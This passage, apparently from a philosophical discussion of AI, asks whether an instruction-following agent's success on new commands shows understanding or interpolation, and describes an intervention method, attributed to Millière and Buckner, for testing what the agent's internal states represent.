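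The instruction "lift a vase" is new to an agent that has only found vases and lifted other things, but both the object and the action are familiar. Following it could count as interpolation if we compare the parts of the instruction rather than the whole. People also rely on familiar words and patterns to understand new sentences, so calling the agent's success interpolation does not by itself show that the agent lacks understanding. It does weaken the argument that the agent must have grasped the rule because it never saw the phrase.

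Behaviour alone may not separate these possibilities, but Millière and Buckner describe a way to look further. Researchers find the internal state that seems to represent a feature, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They can also use this method to examine mistakes. If an agent told to go to the green torch walks to a red one, its internal state might have represented the instructed colour as red, or represented it correctly as green but lost that information before the agent moved. If researchers shift the state from "red" to "green" and the agent then turns to the green torch, that would be evidence that the state represented the colour named in the instruction and had got it wrong, which researchers could not learn from a success rate.
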